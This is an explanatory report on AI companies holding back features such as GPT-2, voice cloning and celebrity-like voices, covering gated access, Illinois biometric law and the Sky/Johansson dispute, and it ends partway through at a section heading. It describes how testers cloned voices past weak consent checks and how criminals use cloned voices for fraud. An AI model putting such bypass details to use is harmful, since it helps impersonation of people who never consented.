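# When AI companies hold back product features: the record on voice cloning, famous voices, face recognition and romantic chat

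## What does it mean for an AI company to hold back a feature?

An AI company holds back a feature when it builds the feature but doesn't release it, sells it only to a few chosen customers, or launches it and later withdraws it. Companies have done this with software that copies a person's voice from a short recording or puts a name to a stranger's face. They usually explain these decisions by the harm the feature could do, such as fraud, stalking, wrongful arrest or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Sceptics reply that companies give up little by promising to hold back a feature, that such promises rarely last, and that somebody else will sell the same thing anyway. The cases in voice cloning, imitation of famous people, face recognition and romantic chat go back far enough to check these objections against what happened.

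Restraint means a company's choice not to offer a feature it could offer, or to limit who may have it, when no law clearly requires this. It comes in five forms:

- Never released: Google built a tool that could identify people from phone photographs and kept it off the market.
- Gated access, where only approved customers get the feature: OpenAI gave Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, to a small group of partners.
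- A customer ban, which shuts out a named kind of buyer or user: Amazon in 2020 stopped police from using its face-recognition service.
- Withdrawn after release: the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023.
- Barred by a content rule, where the model could produce the material and the company forbids it: OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotic chat.

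These ways of holding back overlap, and they differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can drop a content rule overnight. Once it releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, it can't take the model back, so it can only hold back before the release.

### What else a missing feature can mean

A company may leave out a feature because it does not work yet, because the company decides too few people would pay for it, or because a law forbids it outright. None of these counts as restraint, because a company with no worries about harm would have done the same.

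A company's reasons for holding back a feature are hard to tell apart from outside, because the public sees only that the product is missing. A delay for quality should end once the engineers have fixed the faults. If a company says a feature wouldn't make money and its rivals then make plenty from it, that explanation becomes weaker. If the feature is missing only in states with a strict law, that suggests a legal reason. But such clues can take years to appear, and the documents that would settle the matter, such as test results, sales forecasts and legal advice, stay inside the company. A company can also have several reasons at once. A product that is risky, unreliable and of doubtful profit is easy to cancel, and the company can then announce whichever reason sounds best.

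### Scoring GPT-2 twice

Whether a restraint "worked" can be judged by the company outcome, which is whether the company that announced the restraint kept to it, or by the market outcome, which is whether the feature stayed hard for the public to get from anyone. A company can keep its word for a decade while people can easily find a substitute online, meaning a rival product or free model that offers what the company is holding back. OpenAI's handling of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an early, well-documented case in which the two outcomes differed.

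On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to release the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening a user typed. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It gave researchers a much smaller version to experiment with, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish the model, but argued that holding it back would limit how many did so at first and give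 the field time for discussion.

OpenAI may have had reasons other than misuse for withholding the model. Quality was probably not one of them, since a company worried about quality would hardly publish the weaker version and withhold the better one. Still, OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half its samples were reasonable. Publicity is harder to rule out, because a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse is also advertising how good the model is.

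In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan to release larger and larger versions over time and study the effects after each release, which it called staged release. Selected partners in AI and security would get the bigger versions early, an arrangement known as gated access. The public received a model with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million, about half the full size, in August.

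From the start, these decisions depended partly on what other people could already build. In May, OpenAI judged that many groups could train a model as good as the version of GPT-2 it was about to publish, and it counted this as a reason to publish. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but nobody had released a full-size copy to the public. For about six months, several other developers followed OpenAI's example, though they had no obligation to. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large GPT-2. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of its own text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of another.

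*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and put the weights online before OpenAI did. They adapted Grover's code and, like OpenAI, collected web pages by following links from Reddit. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test datasets, their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if the model was hard to copy, and that public models would help people fight machine-written text. But the maker of another replication of the same size reported in *Addendum* that his version performed "significantly worse" than GPT-2, even though it matched the original in most technical details.

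OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), along with what it had learned in nine months. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Staged release favours this kind of decision, because each version already in public hands makes the next one look like a smaller step. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August,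 but said it had finished the schedule anyway to give the field one complete test case.

GPT-2 does well on the company outcome. OpenAI set out a plan in May and followed it to the end, although the plan was always to release the model eventually, and OpenAI had dropped its flat refusal from February after only three months. On the market outcome, holding back delayed access but failed to prevent it. The public could not get a full-size model from anyone for at least six months, and then could get one from two students while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

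No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI's caution may partly explain the lack of misuse, or GPT-2 may have written too unreliably to be worth a criminal's time. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text improved.

Staged release does not always delay wider access by six months, either. In 2022, Stability AI took a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering the model through a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

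### Why rivals make it harder

OpenAI had little money at stake with GPT-2, since it ended up giving the model away. But most of the disputed features are products, and a company deciding whether to sell one has to consider what its competitors will do.

Let V be the profit a firm forgoes by holding back a feature, L the further loss it suffers if a rival releases the feature (for instance, because customers leave), and D the expected cost of releasing it, in lawsuits, fines and damaged reputation. Releasing costs the firm D, while holding back costs V if its rivals also hold back and V + L if one of them releases. The firm picks the cheaper option. With invented values of V = 10 and L = 15, holding back costs 10 if its rivals also hold back and 25 if one of them releases.

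| Cost of releasing (D) | While rivals hold back | Once a rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release (5 is less than 10) | Release (5 is less than 25) |
| 18 | Hold back (18 is more than 10) | Release (18 is less than 25) |
| 40 | Hold back (40 is more than 10) | Hold back (40 is more than 25) |

At D = 5 the firm releases the feature whatever other firms do, and at D = 40 it holds the feature back even if no other firm does. Most of the difficulty arises when D is between V and V + L, because the firm's choice then depends on what other firms do.

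Suppose two large firms both face D = 18. If both hold back, each loses 10. If both release, each loses 18. Both therefore prefer a market without the feature, and self-interest is enough to keep it that way as long as each believes the other will hold back. Then a start-up with no reputation to protect and a D of 5 releases the feature. Each large firm would now lose 25 by holding back, so both release as well, and the public ends up with three sellers. Had the large firms faced D = 40, they would have held back and kept their promises, a good outcome at the company level, but the market outcome would still have been bad because the public would have had the start-up's version.

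D can also change once a company releases the feature. It often falls because blame is shared, and the tenth company to sell a feature gets fewer angry headlines than the first. If a rival's launch cuts a firm's D from 40 to 20, a firm that would have held out alone now does better to release, since 20 is less than 25. But a bad launch can also bring lawsuits or a new law. If D rises from 18 to 30, a firm that was about to follow its rival holds back instead. It is hard to predict whether D will rise or fall, and the direction may matter more than anything the company promised.

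The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that a latecomer recovers everything it lost by waiting. In a crowded market it would probably recover less, which weakens the incentive to follow. The arithmetic also has no separate term for conscience. A company whose leaders refuse on principle acts as though its D were higher than any accountant would estimate, and outsiders cannot determine that value.

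### A law that raises D

Some of D comes from statute. For face recognition in the United States, the most important statute is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), in force since 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before taking their fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, and to tell them first in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. Anyone wronged by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus lawyers' fees.

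Those figures can add up to large sums, depending on what counts as a single violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that every scan created a new claim. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported White Castle's estimate that its damages could pass $17 billion for up to 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. The court noted that judges did not have to award such sums and left it to the legislature to fix the law. The legislature did so in *Public Act 103-0769* (Illinois General Assembly), in effect since 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and that person can recover once. For 9,500 people at the top rate, the collection claims now come to $47.5 million at most.

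On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the new limit applies to lawsuits that were already under way when it passed. In *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, Canter attributes the ruling to the amendment's focus on remedies. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect settlements to shrink as a result.

For a company with millions of users, D is still enormous even at one payment per person. Apple faces a class action over its Photos app, which sorts pictures by the faces in them. *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition* (Mendes, 2026) put the possible cost at more than $30 billion, which would require payments of $5,000 each to about six million people. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a federal judge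 later removed one of three groups of plaintiffs, on 30 September 2026, and let the rest of the case go on. Nobody disputes that Apple gave no notice and obtained no written consent. Apple argues that it neither collects nor possesses biometric data, and the judge left open whether the app's "faceprints" are scans of face geometry.

More than six years into the case, no court has settled whether BIPA covers the feature. If a competitor had left face sorting out of its Illinois app during that time, it could fairly have called the decision either caution or compliance.

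BIPA also exempts state and local government agencies, and contractors while they are working for them, which is relevant to the police cases. A company that sells face recognition to shops in Chicago could owe $1,000 or $5,000 per person under the law, but it would not face that liability for work under contract to the Chicago police.

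## Did refusals to release voice cloning hold?

Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, covers voiceprints as well as faces, but no general American law forbade the sale of voice-cloning software in 2023. In 2023 and 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each declined to release a model that could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. OpenAI and Microsoft now sell voice cloning to customers they approve. Anyone else can get it from a start-up for a monthly fee or download a free model.

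### How a model copies a voice

Developers train a voice-cloning model on many recordings paired with transcripts, until it can predict the sounds a speaker would make reading a given text. Because the recordings come from many people, the model also learns how voices differ in accent and style. When a user supplies a sample of a new voice, an encoder turns the sample into numbers that represent the voice's accent and style. The model then uses those numbers to generate new speech that sounds like the person in the sample.

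OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how the model clones a voice. It takes a 15-second sample and its transcript, starts from random noise, and gradually removes the noise until the result is close to how that speaker would have read the new text. Microsoft's VALL-E models instead convert speech into a string of codes and predict the next codes, much as GPT-2 predicted words. Both approaches are what engineers call "zero-shot", meaning they need no extra training for each new speaker.

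With zero-shot cloning, an impersonator may need no more audio than a voicemail greeting or a clip on social media. The model works the same way whether or not the speaker has agreed, so a company that wants consent has to build a check around the model. It can enforce that check only on its own service.

### Three refusals

Meta announced its speech model Voicebox in June 2023 and said it was not releasing it. According to The Independent's *Meta reveals new ‘Voicebox’ AI that is too risky to release*, Meta trained the model on 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks in six languages, and it could imitate a speaker from two seconds of audio. Meta suggested that Voicebox could give a voice to people who cannot speak, translate speech while keeping the speaker's style, and replace badly recorded words. It withheld the model and the code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but did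 not specify any. It also published a paper on a detector that it called "highly effective" at telling Voicebox's output from real speech. Meta limited its refusal to "at this time" and set no conditions for a later release, so almost any later decision about release would have been consistent with its statement.

OpenAI's refusal was narrower, because it held back only the option of adding a new voice. It had built Voice Engine in late 2022 and began using it for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023, six months before it announced the model on 29 March 2024. In November 2023 it also gave developers six preset voices, for which professional actors had recorded 15-second samples.

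A small group of partners got that option in late 2023, and OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how they used it. The video company HeyGen translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. Livox, which makes communication apps for disabled people, offered its users a choice of natural-sounding voices. Doctors at a hospital system affiliated with Brown University used audio from a video made for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

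With results like these, poor quality is an unlikely reason for holding the model back. OpenAI said it was concerned about impersonation, which it considered especially serious in an election year. Its partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It kept access restricted after the American election in November 2024, so the election can't have been the only reason.

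OpenAI believed that any company deploying synthetic voices broadly should check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. It also wanted a "no-go voice list" to detect and block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people. OpenAI left open whether it would ever deploy Voice Engine widely, even after building both safeguards. In June 2024 it took the same approach with GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, by limiting it to preset voices.

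Microsoft declined to release VALL-E 2, a research model from 2024. According to Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, it was the first zero-shot model to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than genuine recordings from two standard collections on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. (A genuine recording can lose on similarity because people do not sound identical every time they speak.) Microsoft called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it in a product or widen access. It warned that people could use the model to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. It wrote that any real-world version should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voice and a detector for synthetic speech.

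However, Microsoft was already selling voice cloning. Its Personal Voice feature, which lets customers build apps where people can make AI copies of their own voices, became generally available on 21 May 2024 (Li, 2025, *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*). Microsoft was therefore holding back one model, not voice cloning itself. Someone who read only about VALL-E 2 could easily have concluded that Microsoft thought voice cloning was too dangerous to sell.

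### What the public could already buy

The speech start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice cloning service to the public in January 2023, five months before Meta announced Voicebox. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI explained its caution about Voice Engine, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip the state's primary.

The best evidence on how easily the public could clone somebody else's voice comes from an assessment published on 10 March 2025 by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a ticked box or similar declaration that the researchers had the legal right to clone the voice,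 according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The researchers could "easily create" a clone with those four products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), and met no technical barrier to check that the speaker had consented.

Descript and Resemble AI did more. Descript asked for a recording of a consent statement, although Consumer Reports found that users could get around this too. Claburn reported that four of the six companies asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called on the companies to add a technical way to confirm consent, and warned that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law.

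The study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on information from the companies, not all of which replied. These limits affect the findings about the companies' customer data policies more than the cloning test. If four products copied an employee's voice from existing audio after only a declaration, a member of the public could have done the same. The test can't show how often people cloned voices without permission, or how many of them meant harm.

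At least one of the four may have tightened its product only slightly since then. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a draft complaint against Speechify that law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had prepared for state attorneys general and federal regulators. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify still relied on users ticking a box to establish that they had the right to a voice, and that a script-reading step gave little protection. The testers say they used the service, which accepted clips as short as five seconds, to clone the voices of a private individual and a public figure who had not licensed his. Speechify advertised its cheapest plan with cloning at $19 a month. These are allegations from a group that wants regulators to act, but anyone with an account could repeat the tests.

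### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

Criminals do use cloned voices for fraud, as OpenAI feared, but nobody has a good figure for how much of this fraud there is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) put total reported losses from online crime in 2025 above $20 billion. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. Such schemes can involve fake audio of a celebrity or chief executive, but they also use chatbots and fake video, and the figures don't separate these methods.

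Distress scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, are the category closest to what people usually fear from voice cloning. Reported losses from these scams were just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related losses. That figure leaves out other crimes that can involve a cloned voice. For example, criminals back up fraudulent emails with a call that seems to come from a company's finance chief. Victims lost more than $30 million to this general kind of email fraud in cases where they reported some use of AI.

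These figures probably understate the problem, because victims who never realised that the voice was fake would not mention AI. They also can't show a trend, because earlier editions of the FBI's report did not track AI as a separate category, as PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* points out. Some people cite a much larger figure, the $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams reported in 2025 to the FTC, America's consumer-protection regulator. That is nearly three times the 2020 total, but it covers impersonation by every method, including text, email and social media, and most of these methods require no voice.

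None of the figures record which software the criminals used, so they can't show how much fraud a refusal prevented. OpenAI may have prevented some by keeping cloning out of ChatGPT, where a great many people would have come across it by chance, but fraudsters who searched for a cloning tool had at least four services to choose from.

### From refusal to approved customers

Gated access lets a company sell to some customers rather than to everyone or nobody. The businesses most willing to pay for a custom voice are easy to identify and to sue, while a large part of the expected cost of release, D, comes from anonymous users. By selling only to those businesses, a company can earn much of the profit it was giving up without taking on most of that cost.

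On 22 December 2025, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to its Custom Voices product, though still only for "eligible customers" who contacted the company's sales staff. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, nearly 21 months earlier, its examples were mostly reading lessons, health workers and patients who had lost their speech. By the end of 2025 it was promoting custom voices for customer support and "brand avatars". Companies such as ElevenLabs had been serving the same market throughout that period.

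The current rules follow the first of OpenAI's two conditions closely. According to OpenAI, the speaker must record a fixed sentence in one of 16 languages, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice". The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer then supplies a separate sample, which the system rejects if the speaker does not match the consent recording. An organisation can make up to 20 voices.

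Microsoft has similar rules for its newer speech models. Customers who want to clone a voice with MAI-Voice-1, which was in Microsoft's developer catalogue by December 2025, need the company's approval and a recording of the speaker's consent. On 2 June 2026, Microsoft launched a successor that can copy a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, 2026). In a listening test across 11 languages, 45.5% of responses preferred the model's speech, 44% preferred real recordings and the rest were ties. Microsoft had similarly described VALL-E 2 as equal to a human recording when it ruled out a product. Approved customers can now buy the kind of cloning that VALL-E 2 demonstrated.

 

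MAI-Voice-2 comes with one of the two safeguards that Microsoft had called for in a real-world version of VALL-E 2, the speaker's approval. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) requires a recorded consent statement and an application for access. In Microsoft's standard wording for the statement, speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The model card does not mention the other safeguard, a detector for synthetic speech.

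xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began offering its own voice cloning in spring 2026 and is less selective about customers. Its announcement, xAI's *Custom Voices*, describes two checks. The speaker reads out a phrase, which software transcribes and matches in real time, and the system then compares that clip with the full recording to confirm that they come from the same person. According to xAI's developer documentation, customers can make up to 30 voices free of charge through its website, while those who want to create voices from their own software need an enterprise plan. The documentation describes the enterprise route as uploading an audio file, and does not explain how the spoken phrase fits in.

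| Product | Who can clone a voice | Longest sample | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Custom Voices | Eligible customers, through the sales team | 60 seconds | Fixed sentence, matched to the speaker in the sample |
| Microsoft AI MAI-Voice-2 | Customers whose application Microsoft approves | 60 seconds | Recorded statement from the speaker |
| xAI Custom Voices | Website customers in the United States, except Illinois | 120 seconds | Phrase read aloud, matched to the speaker in the sample |

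xAI gives no reason for leaving out Illinois, but BIPA is the obvious candidate. The consent check itself may be part of the difficulty, since it compares numerical summaries of two recordings, and a court might well call those voiceprints. If BIPA is the reason, the Illinois exclusion is legal caution and not restraint.

Microsoft claims that with its system "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", and xAI tells customers that they can't clone someone else's voice. Consumer Reports didn't test Microsoft, xAI or OpenAI, so these claims rest on the companies' own accounts. A consent check has to distinguish a live, willing speaker from a recording or an imitation, and imitations keep getting better. OpenAI and Microsoft also approve customers individually, a second safeguard that xAI's website lacks.

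### The missing list of barred voices

There is no public evidence that OpenAI met its second condition, a list of prominent voices that the system will refuse to copy. Its rules describe the consent sentence and the speaker match but not such a list. OpenAI may have one and not publicize it, since a public description would help people test its limits. It could also argue that it doesn't need the list yet, because it set the condition for broad deployment and still chooses its customers.

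Such a list is feasible, because ElevenLabs has one. Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* reported that the company's "No-Go Voice" technology blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. ElevenLabs was also one of the four companies that accepted a simple declaration of consent in the Consumer Reports test. So in 2025 ElevenLabs gave celebrities some protection that it didn't give the Consumer Reports employee.

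OpenAI has meanwhile given all developers who use its models another way to make voices. They describe a voice in words, such as a warm adult voice with a smooth tone and an unhurried delivery, and the system creates it without a recording or a consent check. OpenAI bans children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Developers may make up to 100 voices this way, including for their own customers, whereas the partners testing Voice Engine could not let individual users create voices. The risks differ because a description contains far less information about a particular person than a recording does. The resulting voice might still resemble someone, and OpenAI warns that the voices are not guaranteed to be unique.

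### What a company can take back

A company that sells voice cloning through its own service can tighten the rules at any time, but Microsoft discovered how little it could do after publishing a model. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, a speech model intended for research that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers and could copy the voice in a sample. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company removed the code eleven days later, after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not specify what they had done.

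By then other people had copies. A project page on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, offered a backup of the code from about two days before the removal. Its maintainers had also saved the models, including the largest version, which Microsoft had deleted. On 6 September, a day after Microsoft explained its decision, they announced unofficial code on the same page for training VibeVoice further. Microsoft had first said the shutdown would last until it was confident that such misuse was no longer possible. In its later notice, it dropped that condition and said only that it had removed the code, but still linked to the weights of a smaller version.

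Microsoft's caution about VALL-E 2 did not become a lasting company policy. It kept that speech model inside the company partly because people might use it for impersonation, but about a year later it gave away another, VibeVoice. Different teams may have weighed the risks differently, or Microsoft may have thought its own model mattered less now that rival models had spread.

When Mistral, an AI company based in Paris, released its speech model Voxtral TTS in March 2026, it held back voice cloning by leaving the voice-copying encoder out of the public weights. People who download the model can generate speech, but they have no ready-made way to turn a new person's recording into the numbers that the generator needs. Mistral sells cloning through its own service, where it can refuse or cut off a customer. A skilled team might be able to train a replacement encoder, but that takes more effort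 than running a finished program.

Mistral's decision also protects its revenue, so it is hard to say how much of it was restraint. It did little to keep cloning away from the public. Two months earlier, in January 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba had released Qwen3-TTS, a family of open-weight speech models that can copy a voice from about three seconds of audio. Anyone without Mistral's encoder could download Alibaba's model instead, and Alibaba had no way to enforce a consent check.

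### Did anyone use the delay?

A delay that fails to keep a feature off the market can still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. OpenAI hoped for this in March 2024. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and called for rules to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where audio came from.

At least some banks kept accepting voiceprints as authentication, although they had an obvious reason to stop. In July 2025, 16 months after OpenAI's appeal, its chief executive Sam Altman complained at a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still did so. His remark does not show how many had stopped. Security advice also remained mixed. In April 2026 SecureWorld warned companies that a familiar voice on the phone was no longer reliable evidence of who was calling, but the same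 list of advice recommended renewed attention to "voice biometric verification".

There has been more progress on legal protection. The Consumer Federation of America cites recent laws against AI impersonation in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington state. These laws are hard to credit to OpenAI's delay, since Tennessee passed its law shortly before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. On tracing audio, OpenAI tells developers to preserve watermarks and other marks of synthetic origin, but this doesn't affect speech from a downloaded model whose user adds no watermark or removes it.

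OpenAI itself made the clearest use of the delay. In 2024 it relied on contracts that required its partners to obtain consent, and it now also has a technical check for consent. This better protects people whose voices might otherwise end up in OpenAI's product, but it doesn't protect them from anyone else's.

### How the refusals score

Judged by what the companies themselves did, OpenAI does fairly well. It restricted access to voice copying for nearly two years while competitors offered it openly. When it widened access, it met the first of its own conditions, but whether it met the second is unconfirmed. Microsoft kept its word about VALL-E 2 only in a narrow sense, because its refusal never covered voice cloning itself, which it sells under other names. Meta does not appear to have released Voicebox, but it promised so little that this counts for less than OpenAI's record.

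The refusals never kept voice cloning off the market. With GPT-2, the public had to wait at least six months for a full-size model, but ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning when Meta announced the first of the three refusals. The refusals may still have slowed the spread of the best-quality cloning, since better models from Meta or OpenAI might have made convincing fakes cheaper or easier to produce sooner. By January 2026, however, anyone with a short recording and a computer able to run Alibaba's model could copy a voice without any company's permission.

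## What keeps AI products from imitating famous people?

The large AI companies mostly pay for famous voices or avoid them, even though their software can copy a film star's voice as easily as a stranger's and the star's is worth far more to them. When they have departed from this practice, they have often backed down within days of a complaint. The best-known case is Sky, a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI withdrew in May 2024 after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected to it. One explanation for the companies' caution is that the victims are easy to identify, rich and able to sue, and that a licence lets the company earn much of the same money lawfully.

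### How OpenAI came to withdraw Sky

OpenAI began looking for voices in early 2023, months before it approached Johansson. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its casting directors put out a call on 10 May 2023, received more than 400 submissions in under a week and cut them to 14. OpenAI picked five actors, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, on 25 September.

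Sky was available in ChatGPT for almost eight months before the dispute. On 10 May 2024 Altman asked Johansson's team whether she might reconsider, and three days later OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o. Many listeners thought the voice sounded like Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film in which she plays an AI that falls in love with a human. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her". OpenAI began discussing Johansson's concerns with her team on 15 May and suspended Sky on 19 May.

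Johansson gave her side the next day. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), she said that her closest friends could not tell the voice from her own and that she had no time to answer the second offer before the launch. She also said that OpenAI took Sky down only "reluctantly", after her lawyers wrote to ask how it had made the voice. Altman replied that OpenAI had never meant Sky to resemble her and had cast the voice actress before contacting Johansson, and he apologised for poor communication. OpenAI added his approaches to Johansson to its published timeline on 22 May, three days after the post first appeared.

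Later reporting supported OpenAI on the casting. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* drew on documents, recordings and interviews with casting directors and the agent of the actress who voiced Sky. OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. In its casting flier, the company asked for "warm, engaging" voices but did not ask for a clone of Johansson. In brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI supplied some of the documents and the agent spoke anonymously, but the recordings are strong evidence against the theory, popular online at the time, that OpenAI had built Sky from Johansson's films.

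It is unclear whether OpenAI wanted its Sky voice to sound like Scarlett Johansson. Someone choosing among the finalists could have liked a voice because it recalled hers in the film *Her*, without telling the actress who recorded Sky. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the final choice. She told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people compared the two voices (Allyn, 2024). At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University measured the resemblance and found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than those of 98% of the roughly 600 actresses they compared, although Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored even closer.

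Both sides agree that Altman asked Johansson twice, that she did not accept, and that OpenAI withdrew the voice, Sky, after her lawyers got involved. They disagree about whether OpenAI intended Sky to sound like her and how willingly it withdrew the voice. OpenAI called the withdrawal a pause, but Sky does not appear to have returned.

### The singers who sued over imitations

Johansson's lawyers could threaten OpenAI even if it had never used a recording of her. Many American states recognize a "right of publicity", which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. In California, two cases about advertisements had extended that right to imitated voices.

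The first was *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her old songs in a car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

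Midler had no copyright claim, because copyright protects fixed works and a voice is not one. A California statute on the use of a person's voice did not help her, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The judges relied instead on common law, the rules that courts build up case by case. "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity," they wrote. But they limited the ruling to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell something. Midler later won $400,000, according to *Right to Publicity*, a set of University of Oregon course notes.

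Four years later, the Ninth Circuit upheld a much larger award in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992). Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, publicly refused to do commercials. An agency promoting Doritos hired Stephen Carter, who had spent more than ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The agency's executive producer tried to get Carter to sound less like Waits and recorded a safer version with another singer. On the day of release, a lawyer told the agency it faced a "high profile" risk of a lawsuit, though he thought such a suit would lack merit. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version anyway, and the agency promised to cover any legal costs.

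The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation and $2 million in punitive damages. The total came to about $2.6 million, including lawyers' fees and a separate award for false endorsement, which the appeals court struck out as duplicating the compensation. Punitive damages matter most for a company weighing D, the expected cost of release, because they can far exceed the price of a licence.

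Waits's case also set a demanding test of resemblance. The trial judge told the jury that people who knew Waits's voice must have believed he was singing, and that being reminded of him was not enough. Many people who joked about *Her* in May 2024 were probably only reminded of Johansson. Johansson's claim that friends could not tell the voice from hers would have helped her more in court.

Johansson would have had more trouble proving that OpenAI imitated her deliberately. In Midler's case, the judges asked why Ford's agency had approached her if her voice had no value to it, and a lawyer could have asked Altman the same question. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that the "her" post and the two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI. But OpenAI hired its actress before approaching Johansson, whereas Ford's agency hired an imitator after Midler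 refused. Johansson got the voice withdrawn without suing, so no court had to decide how much the order mattered.

OpenAI said that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", which is very close to the rule in Midler's case. This may have been a sincere ethical position, but OpenAI could have written the same sentence if it cared only about avoiding lawsuits.

### New rights in Tennessee and a stalled federal bill

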